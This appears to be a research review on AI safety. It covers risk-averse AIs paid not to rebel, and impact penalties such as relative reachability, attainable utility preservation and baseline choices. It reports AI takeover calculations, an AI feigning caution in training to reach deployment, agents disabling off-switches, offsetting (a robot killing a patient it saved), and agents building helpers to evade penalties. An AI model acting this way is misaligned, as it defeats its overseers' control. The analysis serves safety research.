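Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI that cares little about large sums could still be useful for large projects, because it would be cautious only about its own resources. Hedge-fund traders are cautious with their own money too, but their employers design bonuses that lead them to take bigger risks with the fund's. They add that a flatter utility curve describes which gambles the AI prefers, not how hard it works, and that developers can train it to work as hard for its thousandth dollar as for its tenth.

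The reply is weaker for an AI whose own goal is something large, such as human welfare. Caution about resources could make it cautious about welfare too, and a tiny risk of disaster might lead it to refuse an instruction that was almost certain to do great good. The authors accept this and advise against combining the curve with a goal of maximising welfare, preferring an AI that mainly follows instructions within set rules. Early evidence suggests keeping the caution separate may take care, because Zhang and colleagues' training carried over in part to choices about lives saved and a user's money.

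An AI that is nearly certain of winning will rebel no matter what it is offered, as the last row of the payment table shows. Thornley and MacAskill concede this but expect weaker AIs to come first. Those AIs would have to consider that an apparent chance to take over might be a test, and developers could pay them to help make later AIs safe. If payment were certain, even a very capable AI earning $800 in present value would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%.

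It might also wait until its chances were that good. Some AI safety researchers would rather see a misaligned AI try early and fail, because a failed takeover would be more convincing evidence of danger than a confession that developers had paid for. But an AI tries early only if it thinks it might succeed, so this approach carries some risk that it does.

Outsiders could also try to buy the AI's loyalty. The authors answer that developers can build a better record of payment, and that an outsider cannot make up for low credibility with a bigger offer. An AI that thinks the developers' $394 has a 51% chance of arriving will turn down a 50% chance of getting the universe. But the same arithmetic favors any outsider the AI trusts more than the developers. If the AI thought an outsider's payment had a 60% chance of arriving, about $180 would be enough to outbid them.

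Threats are harder to handle because the curve has an upper limit but no lower one. Suppose an AI likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, and its score is the number of blue minus the number of red. With a = 0.01, it would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Thornley and MacAskill argue that such an AI may still not seize power to prevent a catastrophe, because it would care almost as much about making one less severe. Making 394 blue paperclips alongside the 2,000 red ones removes about 98% of the lost utility, so a likely payment of blue paperclips can be worth more to the AI than a takeover attempt that is slightly less likely to succeed.

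This works because the catastrophe threatens the AI whether it rebels or cooperates, so its size cancels out of the comparison. With blackmail, the loss follows only if the AI refuses. Each extra 100 red paperclips in the threat makes it about 2.7 times as bad, while the AI's wage stays the same. A blackmailer could therefore outweigh any fixed wage by threatening something terrible enough, even if the AI thought the threat very unlikely to be carried out.

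A reflective AI might decide that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe is absurd. The paper accepts that this preference looks unwise to people, but argues that it isn't an inconsistency a clever AI would need to correct. The AI still maximises expected utility, so nobody can lead it into a certain loss through a series of trades that it accepts one by one. Repeating a bet that it refuses doesn't make it accept the series either. It refuses the coin toss for +$60 or −$50 because the average of e^(−aX), where X is the gain or loss, is about 1.10, and it refuses any bet for which this average is above 1. The averages multiply for independent bets, so ten tosses give about 2.6 and are even less acceptable. Someone with logarithmic utility, by contrast, may refuse one bet but accept a long series of them. This is a good answer to the worry about inconsistency, though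 an AI could still lose the trait through later training.

The most serious doubt is whether an AI trained to be cautious would stay cautious when it had a real opportunity to take over, which no developer can safely offer as a test. An AI that already wanted vast resources could choose the safe gambles in training to reach deployment. Thornley and MacAskill hope to instil caution before an AI is capable of such a plan. In an experiment they cite, a single pass through 32 examples made OpenAI's GPT-4o choose cautiously and describe itself as cautious. They also argue that many different sets of preferences would do, because developers need only a general preference for likely wages over less likely conquest, whatever else the AI wants. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a co-author wrote that he was unsure whether superintelligent AIs could be made reliably risk-averse in situations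 far from their training. He thought the chances somewhat better for less capable AIs, which could then help with the rest.

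## How impact penalties measure change

The objectives described so far contain no term for the vase. An impact penalty adds one without naming vases, by subtracting an amount that grows with how much the agent has changed the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form:

total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ is the baseline state. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and the weight β sets the penalty for each unit of deviation. Designers can choose the baseline in several ways, but the measures are easiest to compare if the baseline is always the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

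A penalty works best with a bounded objective. If every extra paperclip is worth as much as the last, the reward for making enough of them will outweigh the penalty for almost any amount of damage. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) therefore requires a task reward with an upper limit that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty.

### Coarse features of the world

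Every action changes the position of some atoms forever, so a penalty on all physical change would be useless. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe the world by a very long list of variables and ignore any change that affects none of them. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions or billions of such variables, so that the AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them.

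One version of their penalty is

R = max |P(V if the AI is on) − P(V if the AI is off)|

where V is a complete set of values for the variables, and the maximum is over all such sets. The AI works out these probabilities itself, so it pays only for changes it can predict. Suppose it makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and the apricots put him in the mood to vote for the eventual winner. The AI could not have foreseen this, so its probabilities for the result hardly depend on whether it was on, and the penalty is small.

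Breaking a vase adds nothing to the penalty unless one of the variables depends on the vase, and even then it may add little. Suppose the other variables have 1,000 equally likely combinations of values, and the vase stays whole if the AI is off. Breaking it moves a probability of 0.001 from each combination with a whole vase to the matching one with a broken vase, so R, the largest single change, is only 0.001. If an AI instead forced the whole world into one combination, that combination's probability would rise from 0.001 to 1, and R would be 0.999. The formula therefore gives a large penalty when an AI steers the world towards one outcome, but it can give a very small one for damage that leaves everything else as uncertain as before. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions, and one that added up all the changes in probability would count the broken vase in full.

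### States the agent can still reach

Another approach is to check whether the agent could return to the baseline state. It cannot mend a broken vase, so it would receive a penalty for breaking one. But this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the agent would receive the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability, which counts how many states the agent has made harder to reach. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is the highest expected value of γᴺ that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y and γ is 1 or slightly less. If γ is 1 and nothing is left to chance, R(x; y) is simply 1 when the agent can get there and 0 when it can't. The measure is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

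d(s; s′) = average of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose γ is 1 and the workshop agent can go anywhere and break any object, but can't repair any of them. If it breaks the vase, it can never again reach a state in which the vase is whole. The vase is whole in half of all the states, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second object raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking a third raises it to 0.875.

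The penalty rises with each broken object, as intended, but each one adds only half as much as the one before. This matters when the task itself requires breaking things, as in Krakovna and colleagues' example of making an omelette. Breaking three eggs brings the penalty to 0.875, and breaking the vase as well adds only 0.0625, an eighth of what it would add if nothing else were broken.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in small grid worlds, including the one from *AI Safety Gridworlds* in which a box blocks the way to the goal. On a scale where 0 means pushing the box into the corner and 1 is the best possible behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0 and one with relative reachability scored close to 1. An agent with the simpler penalty for being unable to return also scored 0. Even the careful push cannot be fully undone, because the agent can move the box back but ends up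 on the other side of it. Both pushes therefore received the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter route.

### Auxiliary objectives

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggested checking that an AI makes little difference to any of a large set of utility functions. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) developed a related method called attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary objectives. The agent does not have to pursue these goals, but its ability to pursue them should stay about the same.

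For each auxiliary objective i, let Qᵢ(a) be the total reward the agent could expect on that objective if it took action a now and then did its best to achieve i. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward for action a is then

R(a) − β × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(∅)

where R(a) is the task reward and both sums run over the auxiliary objectives. Dividing by the second sum makes the penalty a share of what the agent could achieve after doing nothing, so it doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

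The table applies this to the workshop, using invented values for three auxiliary objectives and treating each plan as a single action. Walking round the vase leaves a little less time for sorting wire. Breaking the vase makes it unusable for flowers and scatters shards over the floor. Locking the creator's door prevents interruptions, so the agent can get more done.

| Auxiliary objective | Do nothing | Walk round the vase | Go through the vase | Go through it and lock the door |
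|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep the floor | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Sort the wire | 6 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 0 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Sum divided by 20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With β = 0.1, the agent walks round the vase because that scores highest, at 0.98 − 0.005 = 0.975. Going through the vase scores 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94, and going through it and locking the door scores 0.995 − 0.06 = 0.935.

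The formula counts gains as well as losses, even though people rarely mind if an AI becomes better at sorting wire. If the penalty counted only losses, it would be 0.50 for breaking the vase and 0.45 for breaking the vase and locking the door, so the agent could reduce its penalty by shutting the creator out. Turner and colleagues chose to count gains because an agent that avoids being switched off is better able to pursue almost any objective, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from avoiding shutdown.

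"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" reports tests of its method in five grid worlds. In three of them, the agent could reach its goal by pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling an off-switch. The other two tested for problems caused by the baseline. The agent earned 1 for finishing the task, and causing the side effect took 2 off a score it never saw. Each of its 30 auxiliary objectives gave every state of the grid a random reward between 0 and 1.

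An ordinary agent pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into the person and disabled the switch. The full method, which used a model of the world to predict delayed effects, passed all five tests. A version that learned without a model still disabled the switch, as did an agent using relative reachability, which counts only losses. Krakovna and colleagues also found that, with the do-nothing baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled an off-switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone.

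Surprisingly, random objectives worked, and as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues say this is because very different goals often depend on the same things. For example, a crate stuck in a corner affects every objective that gives a high reward to states with the crate elsewhere.

This explanation is convincing for a grid with a few squares and one crate, where almost any random objective depends on the crate's position. In a real workshop, a random objective might depend mostly on how the dust is arranged. Turner and colleagues speculate that more complex settings would need a small set of objectives related to the task. For example, designers could first train an agent to handle vases, clean and use factory equipment, then penalise it for changing its ability to do those things.

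### Future tasks

Turner and colleagues want the agent to keep its options open because designers may have to correct its objective later, and a correction is useless if the agent can no longer pursue the right objective. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts instead from the idea that people may later want the agent to do a different task in the same place. It adds a reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, each defined as reaching a particular state, rather than subtracting a penalty.

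Suppose a future task would take n steps from the agent's actual position and n′ steps if the agent had done nothing. In a deterministic environment, the reward for that task is proportional to the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the task is to put flowers in the vase. If the task would take 10 steps after doing nothing and 12 after walking round the vase, walking round reduces the reward from 0.904 to 0.886. Breaking the vase reduces it to zero, a loss about fifty times as large.

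Taking the smaller number ensures that the agent gains nothing by making a future task easier than it would have been. It also gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, because the amount lost on each task is max(γⁿ′ − γⁿ, 0). The 2020 paper adds a reason for the measure and a natural way to improve it, since designers could replace the uniform distribution over future tasks with one learned from people.

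The experiments compared this reward with no extra reward and with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. In two of the worlds, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent had to collect coins, which disappeared when taken, and could reach them faster by pushing boxes into places where the boxes could not be retrieved. The table gives the average number of side effects per attempt.

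| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned approximation | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the ability to return failed whenever the task required something irreversible, such as taking a coin. The exact future-task method prevented every side effect where it could run, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with only three boxes. The approximation, a small neural network that estimated how reachable each goal was, prevented about two-thirds of the side effects in that puzzle. These results support the idea behind the measure, but the test worlds were far simpler than a workshop.

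### Choosing the weight

In the example with three auxiliary objectives, the agent walks round the vase when β is between about 0.03 and 19.6. Below that range, it chooses the locked-door plan because the extra reliability outweighs the penalty, and above it, the agent does nothing.

Designers can easily find a suitable range of penalty weights if they know which behaviour they want. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designers' true preferences. Outside a grid world, designers have no such measure for side effects they haven't thought of. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. In their worlds, a weight β above 1 stopped the agent from finishing. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue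 the auxiliary objectives and received a penalty of β. The total reward for finishing was therefore 1 − β, which is negative when β is above 1.

Armstrong and Levinstein thought the same procedure was unsafe. Designers might lower the weight a million times while the AI did nothing, and the next reduction might take it straight to dangerous behaviour. They also thought there might be no safe weight. Even a harmless success might have a large impact, because people would notice and discuss anything a powerful AI did, which could change economic policy or the development of later AIs.

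The arithmetic shows when this happens. Suppose doing nothing scores zero, a safe plan has task reward u₁ and impact d₁, and a dangerous plan has a higher reward u₂ and a larger impact d₂. The agent prefers the safe plan to doing nothing if β is below u₁/d₁, and prefers it to the dangerous plan if β is above (u₂ − u₁)/(d₂ − d₁). Some weight satisfies both conditions only if

u₁/d₁ > u₂/d₂

so the safe plan has to earn more reward per unit of impact than the dangerous one. In the workshop it easily does, with 0.98/0.05 = 19.6 against 0.995/0.60 = 1.66. But suppose news of the agent's success had such wide effects that walking round the vase had an impact of 0.500 and the locked-door plan 0.505. The ratios would be 1.96 and 1.97. As the designers lowered the weight, the agent would do nothing until β fell below 1.97, and would then break the vase and lock the door.

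In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues used the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task. Choosing the weight this way requires no knowledge of the side effects. It works if a safe plan is the first to become worthwhile as the weight falls. With ratios of 1.96 and 1.97, it would select the locked-door plan.

### Adjusting the weight in language-model agents

A language model acting in a text game or on a computer has no short list of states whose reachability it could calculate. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the structure of attainable utility preservation but replace the auxiliary objectives with scores from several evaluators, which can be smaller language models. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

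U(a) − βₜ × Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where U(a) is the agent's own score for the action, qᵢ(a) is the score from evaluator i, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. The weight βₜ changes as the agent works. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, which records how bad the result was, and sets

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ + η × (ℓₜ − α)

where α is the average loss the designers will accept and η controls the size of each adjustment. With α and η both 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions cancel one violation, so the weight holds steady when one action in ten is a violation.

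Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions the average loss is at most

α + ((β̄ − β₀)/η + 1)/T

where β₀ is the initial weight and β̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. The proof is short. Adding up the adjustments shows that the average loss differs from α by exactly the total change in the weight divided by ηT. The weight can never rise more than η above β̄, because beyond β̄ the agent takes only the baseline action, which by assumption causes no loss, and the weight falls again.

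The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, but the limit can be loose at first. If β̄ is 1, β₀ is 0, and α and η are both 0.1, the limit is 21% after 100 actions and 11.1% after 1,000. The guarantee also requires at least one evaluator to score each action differently from the baseline. If every evaluator gave the plan that breaks the vase the same score as the baseline, that plan would receive no penalty, however large the weight.

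Tests of the method used two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as stealing, deception and spying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions for their value in the game. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the agent was not penalized for violations it could not avoid. Each result is the average of ten runs of 100 steps.

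| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violation rates stayed close to the targets. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a target of 15% reduced violations by about two-fifths (the paper describes this as halving them) without reducing the reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced the reward by about a fifth, so whether limiting violations lowers the reward depends on the game. The paper also reports rates near the targets for a coding agent instructed to misbehave.

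An adjustable weight can also do better than a fixed one. In a simulated grid where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, an agent with a fixed weight waited too long in winter and did more harm in summer. When the two agents harmed animals on about the same share of steps (22.5% and 22.9%), the one with the adjustable weight earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for the one with the fixed weight.

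The game experiments test the adjustable weight better than they test the evaluators. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already counted the violations in every available action to find the baseline action, so the system could have used those counts to avoid violations directly. In the workshop, the designers would have to recognise the broken vase as a loss before the weight could respond to it.

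The method also doesn't try to eliminate violations. During a run of harmless actions, the weight keeps falling until the agent commits a violation. Without a lower limit, the weight can become negative, which rewards the agent for departing from the baseline. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a limit on the long-run rate of violations is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Because the rule responds only after a violation, it can't prevent a first violation that is irreversible.

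### Harmful change and required change

A reachability measure doesn't account for which states people want. It penalises the agent both for breaking eggs and for breaking vases, and only the task reward makes the agent treat them differently. The agent must break eggs to make an omelette and earn the reward, but it can go round a vase with little loss of reward. The penalty therefore prevents damage that the agent can easily avoid, but not damage that earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty. It may also prevent a beneficial change that earns only a small reward.

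Relative reachability can also penalise an improvement. If the agent throws out oily rags that might set fire to the workshop, it makes states with a burning workshop harder to reach. The measure counts this as a loss, just as it counts the loss of states with a whole vase. A measure based on the positions of objects can miss a harm, because an agent that reads the creator's diary and puts it back leaves every object where it was and gets no penalty for spying.

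Armstrong and Levinstein accept that people want an AI to have little negative impact rather than little impact overall, and that nobody can define negative impact in advance. They propose exempting the intended result from the penalty, because designers know much more about what they want than about everything that could go wrong. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand shares, and a share is picked at random if the AI is off. The penalty would compare worlds with the AI on and off, but only those in which the chosen share turned out to be the best. It would therefore exclude the resulting wealth but still count any other difference the AI made. This works only for results that could have come about without the AI, and it does not make the recommendation itself safe.

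Designers can also put human values into the measure. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, and learning those weights from human feedback. Overman and Bayati's evaluators go further and judge honesty and harm directly. Each addition makes the measure better at detecting harm but gives up some of the original advantage of not requiring designers to know what to protect.

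Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, label tools by their effects instead of measuring change. Each software tool in their simulated office is labelled as one that only calculates, reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible, and the agent must ask the user before using the last kind. They class sending an email as irreversible because the recipient will have read it. A count of altered records would miss this, since the mailbox gains only one message. Before extra training, a small language model sent or deleted things without confirmation 94 times in one set of tests. After training, it asked before using familiar tools but did so much less often with tools it had not seen, apparently because it had learned the tools' names instead of their effects.

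The review *Low impact agency* (2023) concludes that researchers have not yet solved even the problem of defining low impact. The grid-world experiments suggest that a measure without human values can prevent some side effects when most objectives depend on the same few objects. In a real workshop, switching the agent off would still interfere with nearly every objective, but breaking a vase would interfere with very few. An agent with thousands of auxiliary objectives might receive almost no penalty for breaking the vase unless somebody had made sure that several of those objectives involved vases.

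## Which world an impact penalty compares with

An impact penalty needs a baseline, and comparing with a world in which the agent did nothing leaves open when it stopped acting. Suppose the workshop agent starts at nine and it is now noon. Designers usually choose one of three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the workshop as it was at nine.
- The never-acted baseline is the workshop as it would be at noon if the agent had done nothing since nine.
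- The stepwise baseline is the workshop as it would be at noon if the agent had done everything it really did up to its latest action, and had then done nothing instead of that action.

Krakovna and colleagues write these as s₀, sₜ⁽⁰⁾ and sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, where the number in brackets is the time from which the agent does nothing. The first two are the same state if only the agent changes anything, but they differ once the world contains other people, weather or a clock.

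### Blocking other people's changes

A starting-state baseline counts every change since the agent started, whoever caused it. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2018 with a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there just as fast without touching the dish. With relative reachability or attainable utility preservation measured from the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because nobody can restore eaten sushi and the penalty would count its loss. The researchers call this interference.

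"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" (2020) gives an exact test for whether an agent has an incentive to interfere. The test sets the task reward to zero, leaving only the side-effect term. The agent has an incentive to interfere if it can then do better by departing from the default course of events than by following it.

This happens easily. Suppose the agent can let the customer eat the sushi or hold it back indefinitely, and it gets a reward for staying able to do a future task. The task needs whole sushi with probability F₀ and an empty dish with probability F₁. Holding the sushi back is better whenever

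F₀ > (1 − γ) × F₁

With γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless the empty dish is at least 100 times as likely to be needed, because it can always let the customer eat a moment later but can't get the sushi back. In the 2020 experiments, an agent with this reward and no baseline interfered in every attempt. Comparing with a world where the agent never acted eliminated the interference in the exact version and cut it from 0.64 to 0.05 times per attempt in the learned approximation.

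### Undoing its own good work

An agent that compares outcomes with the world in which it never acted has no reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because he eats it in that world too. Designers have to define "never acted". Armstrong and Levinstein propose sending the AI's start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline is then the world in which the gas blocked the signal, a real possibility to which the AI can assign probabilities. This baseline is slightly odd, because people who found that their AI had not started would probably try again, and the AI would have to leave those attempts out.

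The larger problem is that the task is never done in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for its success as long as the success lasts. Suppose a medical robot earns 10 points for giving an antidote to a patient who would otherwise die that day. Each day he survives, the world differs from the baseline and the robot loses 1 point. Over five days, the robot scores 10 − 5 = 5 if it lets him live, but 10 − 1 = 9 if it kills him after one day.

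Researchers call this offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues produced it in an agent that was rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end and broke. The agent took the vase off, earned the reward, and then put the vase back. The wiki article *low impact* gives a larger-scale example, an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the world's annual death statistics constant.

Offsetting also depends on how the penalty measures change. Relative reachability with γ = 1 did not cause offsetting, because an agent that has saved the vase can still put it back. Every state is therefore still reachable, and there is no penalty for offsetting to remove. With γ below 1, the penalty also depended on the extra time needed to reach a state with a broken vase, so the agent put the vase back.

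In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues suggested rewarding the result for as long as it lasts. If the medical robot earns 2 points for each day the patient is alive and loses 1 to the impact penalty, it scores 1 a day, or 5 over five days, while killing him after one day leaves it with 1. This works because the patient's survival is the task. It would not stop the AI that cured cancer, because an AI rewarded for a world without cancer keeps its whole reward if the cured patients die of something else. The designers would have to reward what the cure was for, which they may not have written down.

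### Comparing one step at a time

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. Once the robot has given the antidote, the patient is alive in the baseline too. The robot then gets no further penalty for his survival, but would get a new one for killing him.

However, harm already under way also becomes part of the baseline. Once the agent has dropped a vase from a tall building, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing more, so the broken vase is the default outcome and the agent receives no penalty for it.

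To count delayed effects, designers can simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. They run the simulation once from the state its action produced and once from the state that inaction would have produced, then compare the two futures. For an auxiliary objective, Krakovna and colleagues average over the whole simulated future:

(1 − γ) × Σ γᵏ × V(k)

where V(k) is how well the agent could still do on the objective after k steps of doing nothing. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a belt that will break it two steps later, and V is 1 while the agent could still rescue the vase and 0 afterwards. The average is 1 if the agent leaves the vase alone and (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ² if it puts the vase on the belt. With γ = 0.99, the difference is 0.98. Without the simulation it would be zero, because the vase is still whole and within reach.

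The same simulation explains why one version of Turner and colleagues' agent left the off-switch alone while another disabled it. If an auxiliary objective gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, then with their γ of 0.996, disabling the switch now and staying on forever is worth 250. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, which is worth 249. Comparing only one step ahead therefore gives a penalty of 1. Simulating nine steps of inaction takes the comparison past the shutdown, so the penalty is about 250.

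This protection is hard to provide because the agent needs a model of how the world, including the people in it, would behave if the agent did nothing, and has to run that model for every action it considers. Turner and colleagues gave their planning agents a perfect model of a small grid. Krakovna and colleagues' agent learned by trial and error, but they still used a perfect model to predict the results of doing nothing. A nine-step simulation also misses anything that happens after the ninth step. Krakovna and colleagues' average has no such cut-off, but their shortcut for calculating it works only when nothing is random.

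Even a perfect simulation can give the agent the wrong incentive. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent has to leave a house to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The agent receives the penalty for a broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because in the simulation it then stands still and the wind blows in. Closing the door behind it would save the vase but wouldn't remove the penalty. Since closing the door takes time, the agent leaves it open. With the never-acted baseline, it would receive the penalty only if the vase broke, so it would close the door.

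Closing the door is also offsetting, but of a kind that people want. The stepwise baseline removes the motive for both kinds of offsetting, so the 2020 paper recommends the never-acted baseline, with the task reward written so that the agent does not undo the task itself. Krakovna and colleagues had preferred the stepwise baseline in 2018. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a forum post Krakovna published in July 2020 under the name Vika, treats the choice as a trade-off, which seems right. The newer recommendation relies more on the task reward, the part of the objective that was incomplete to begin with.

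Doing nothing can also be a bad default. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment would lead to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but only for driving, and nobody has a general rule for choosing a default.

### Helpers that keep the penalty low

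An agent can also change what the penalty measures without changing the baseline. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how an agent could do this by building a second agent. In the example, a robot on a grid, with parts for a second robot nearby, earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button. The penalty is attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary objective, pressing a red button. The red button is eight moves away, so the robot's ability to achieve that objective is γ⁸.

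With a stepwise baseline that looks only one step ahead, the robot can avoid the penalty completely:

1. It assembles a helper without legs and programs it to do nothing for two turns, then to do whatever the robot wants done.
2. It attaches the legs and switches the helper on. The robot's own quickest way to the red button is still to walk there, and the helper won't move soon enough to get in the way. The robot's ability is still γ⁸, so there is no penalty.
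3. It does nothing from then on. Doing nothing never has a penalty under this baseline, whatever the helper is doing.

Simulating inaction restores some of the protection. The robot is idle both in the simulation and in reality, so the helper cannot behave well in the simulation and badly in reality. If the simulation used any other default behaviour, the robot could program the helper to behave well only when it saw the robot acting that way.

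The never-acted baseline doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the penalty covers only gains in ability, the robot has to stay at least eight moves from the red button, which rules out the short way to the blue button and leaves a corridor of 28 moves. But the robot can build a helper that takes the short way in 9 moves. If building it takes 10 turns and γ is 0.99, the robot's reward is 0.99¹⁹ = 0.83 with the helper and 0.99²⁸ = 0.75 without it. The helper passes one move from the red button, but the penalty measures only what the robot could achieve, and the robot is still eight moves away. This works only if the helper doesn't take orders. If the robot could send it to the button by shouting, the helper's position would count as part of the robot's ability.

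The penalty still constrains the helper somewhat. If the helper were going to press the red button, the robot could achieve that objective just by waiting, so its measured ability would rise. The penalty was meant to stop the robot from gaining power, but now it only stops the helper from using that power on the auxiliary objectives.

A similar trick would work in the workshop. Locking the creator's door made the agent better able to sort wire, because nobody interrupted it, and the penalty counted that gain. Suppose the agent instead builds a helper that locks the door but is programmed to interrupt the agent as often as the creator would have if the agent ever starts sorting wire. The agent's ability to sort wire then stays the same, so the penalty has no gain to count. The agent never sorts wire, so the helper never interrupts it, and the creator is still locked in.

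According to Armstrong, a helper can get around all the main measures under a stepwise baseline. Under the never-acted baseline, the long list of variables that he and Levinstein proposed still works because it describes the world rather than anyone's abilities. Relative reachability also works, since it penalises lost ability and the agent can't hide a loss by giving away its own capabilities, but attainable utility preservation mostly fails.

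According to Armstrong, any penalty that depends on what the agent could do in future has this weakness. The agent can lower such a penalty by restricting itself, with or without a helper. For example, a robot that first made itself unable to turn could walk straight past the red button, because it could no longer reach the button. A satisficer is indifferent to what its helper does, but this kind of penalty gives an agent a reason to build a helper.

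The obvious repair is to count the helper's abilities as well. Designers would then need a rule for recognising a helper, which can be as simple as the boulder that the robot sets rolling towards the blue button in Armstrong's example. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it chose a different direction, because a boulder can't choose. Another repair is to penalise the agent whenever anyone becomes better at an auxiliary objective, but the agent would then have a reason to stop people learning new skills.

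It is uncertain how well the trick would work outside a grid. With thousands of auxiliary objectives, a helper would have to keep the agent's ability at each one unchanged. Armstrong replies that a capable helper could meet many conditions at once. The agent also doesn't need a penalty of zero, only a lower one than it would incur by doing the job itself.

### Effects that nobody can predict

Weather is chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow into large ones. Whether an AI makes breakfast could eventually determine whether a hurricane forms. The research group AI Impacts points out that chaos limits how well any intelligence can predict some things, so making the agent smarter would not remove this difficulty.

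The forum post *The mathematics of reduced impact* deals with this by estimating probabilities with the AI on and with it off, then taking the difference. Suppose a city has a 10% chance of a hurricane next year in either case, but chaos makes the two outcomes independent. The difference in probability is zero. If the penalty instead compared one particular world with the AI on to one with it off, only one of them would have the hurricane 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), whatever the AI did. An agent that incurs this penalty anyway has less reason not to steer the weather, a problem that *low impact* calls "chaotic permissiveness".

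Comparing probabilities can miss damage that the agent causes. In another example from the 2020 paper, a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of visits. People want the agent neither to interfere with the visitor nor to break the vase itself. But if the agent kept the visitor out and broke the vase one time in ten, the probability of a broken vase would still be 10%, and a penalty based only on the vase would be zero. Krakovna and colleagues propose comparing worlds in which chance events turn out the same way. They can do this in a simulation by reusing the same random numbers, but they don't know how to do it elsewhere. This method also brings back the hurricane problem, which comparing probabilities avoids.

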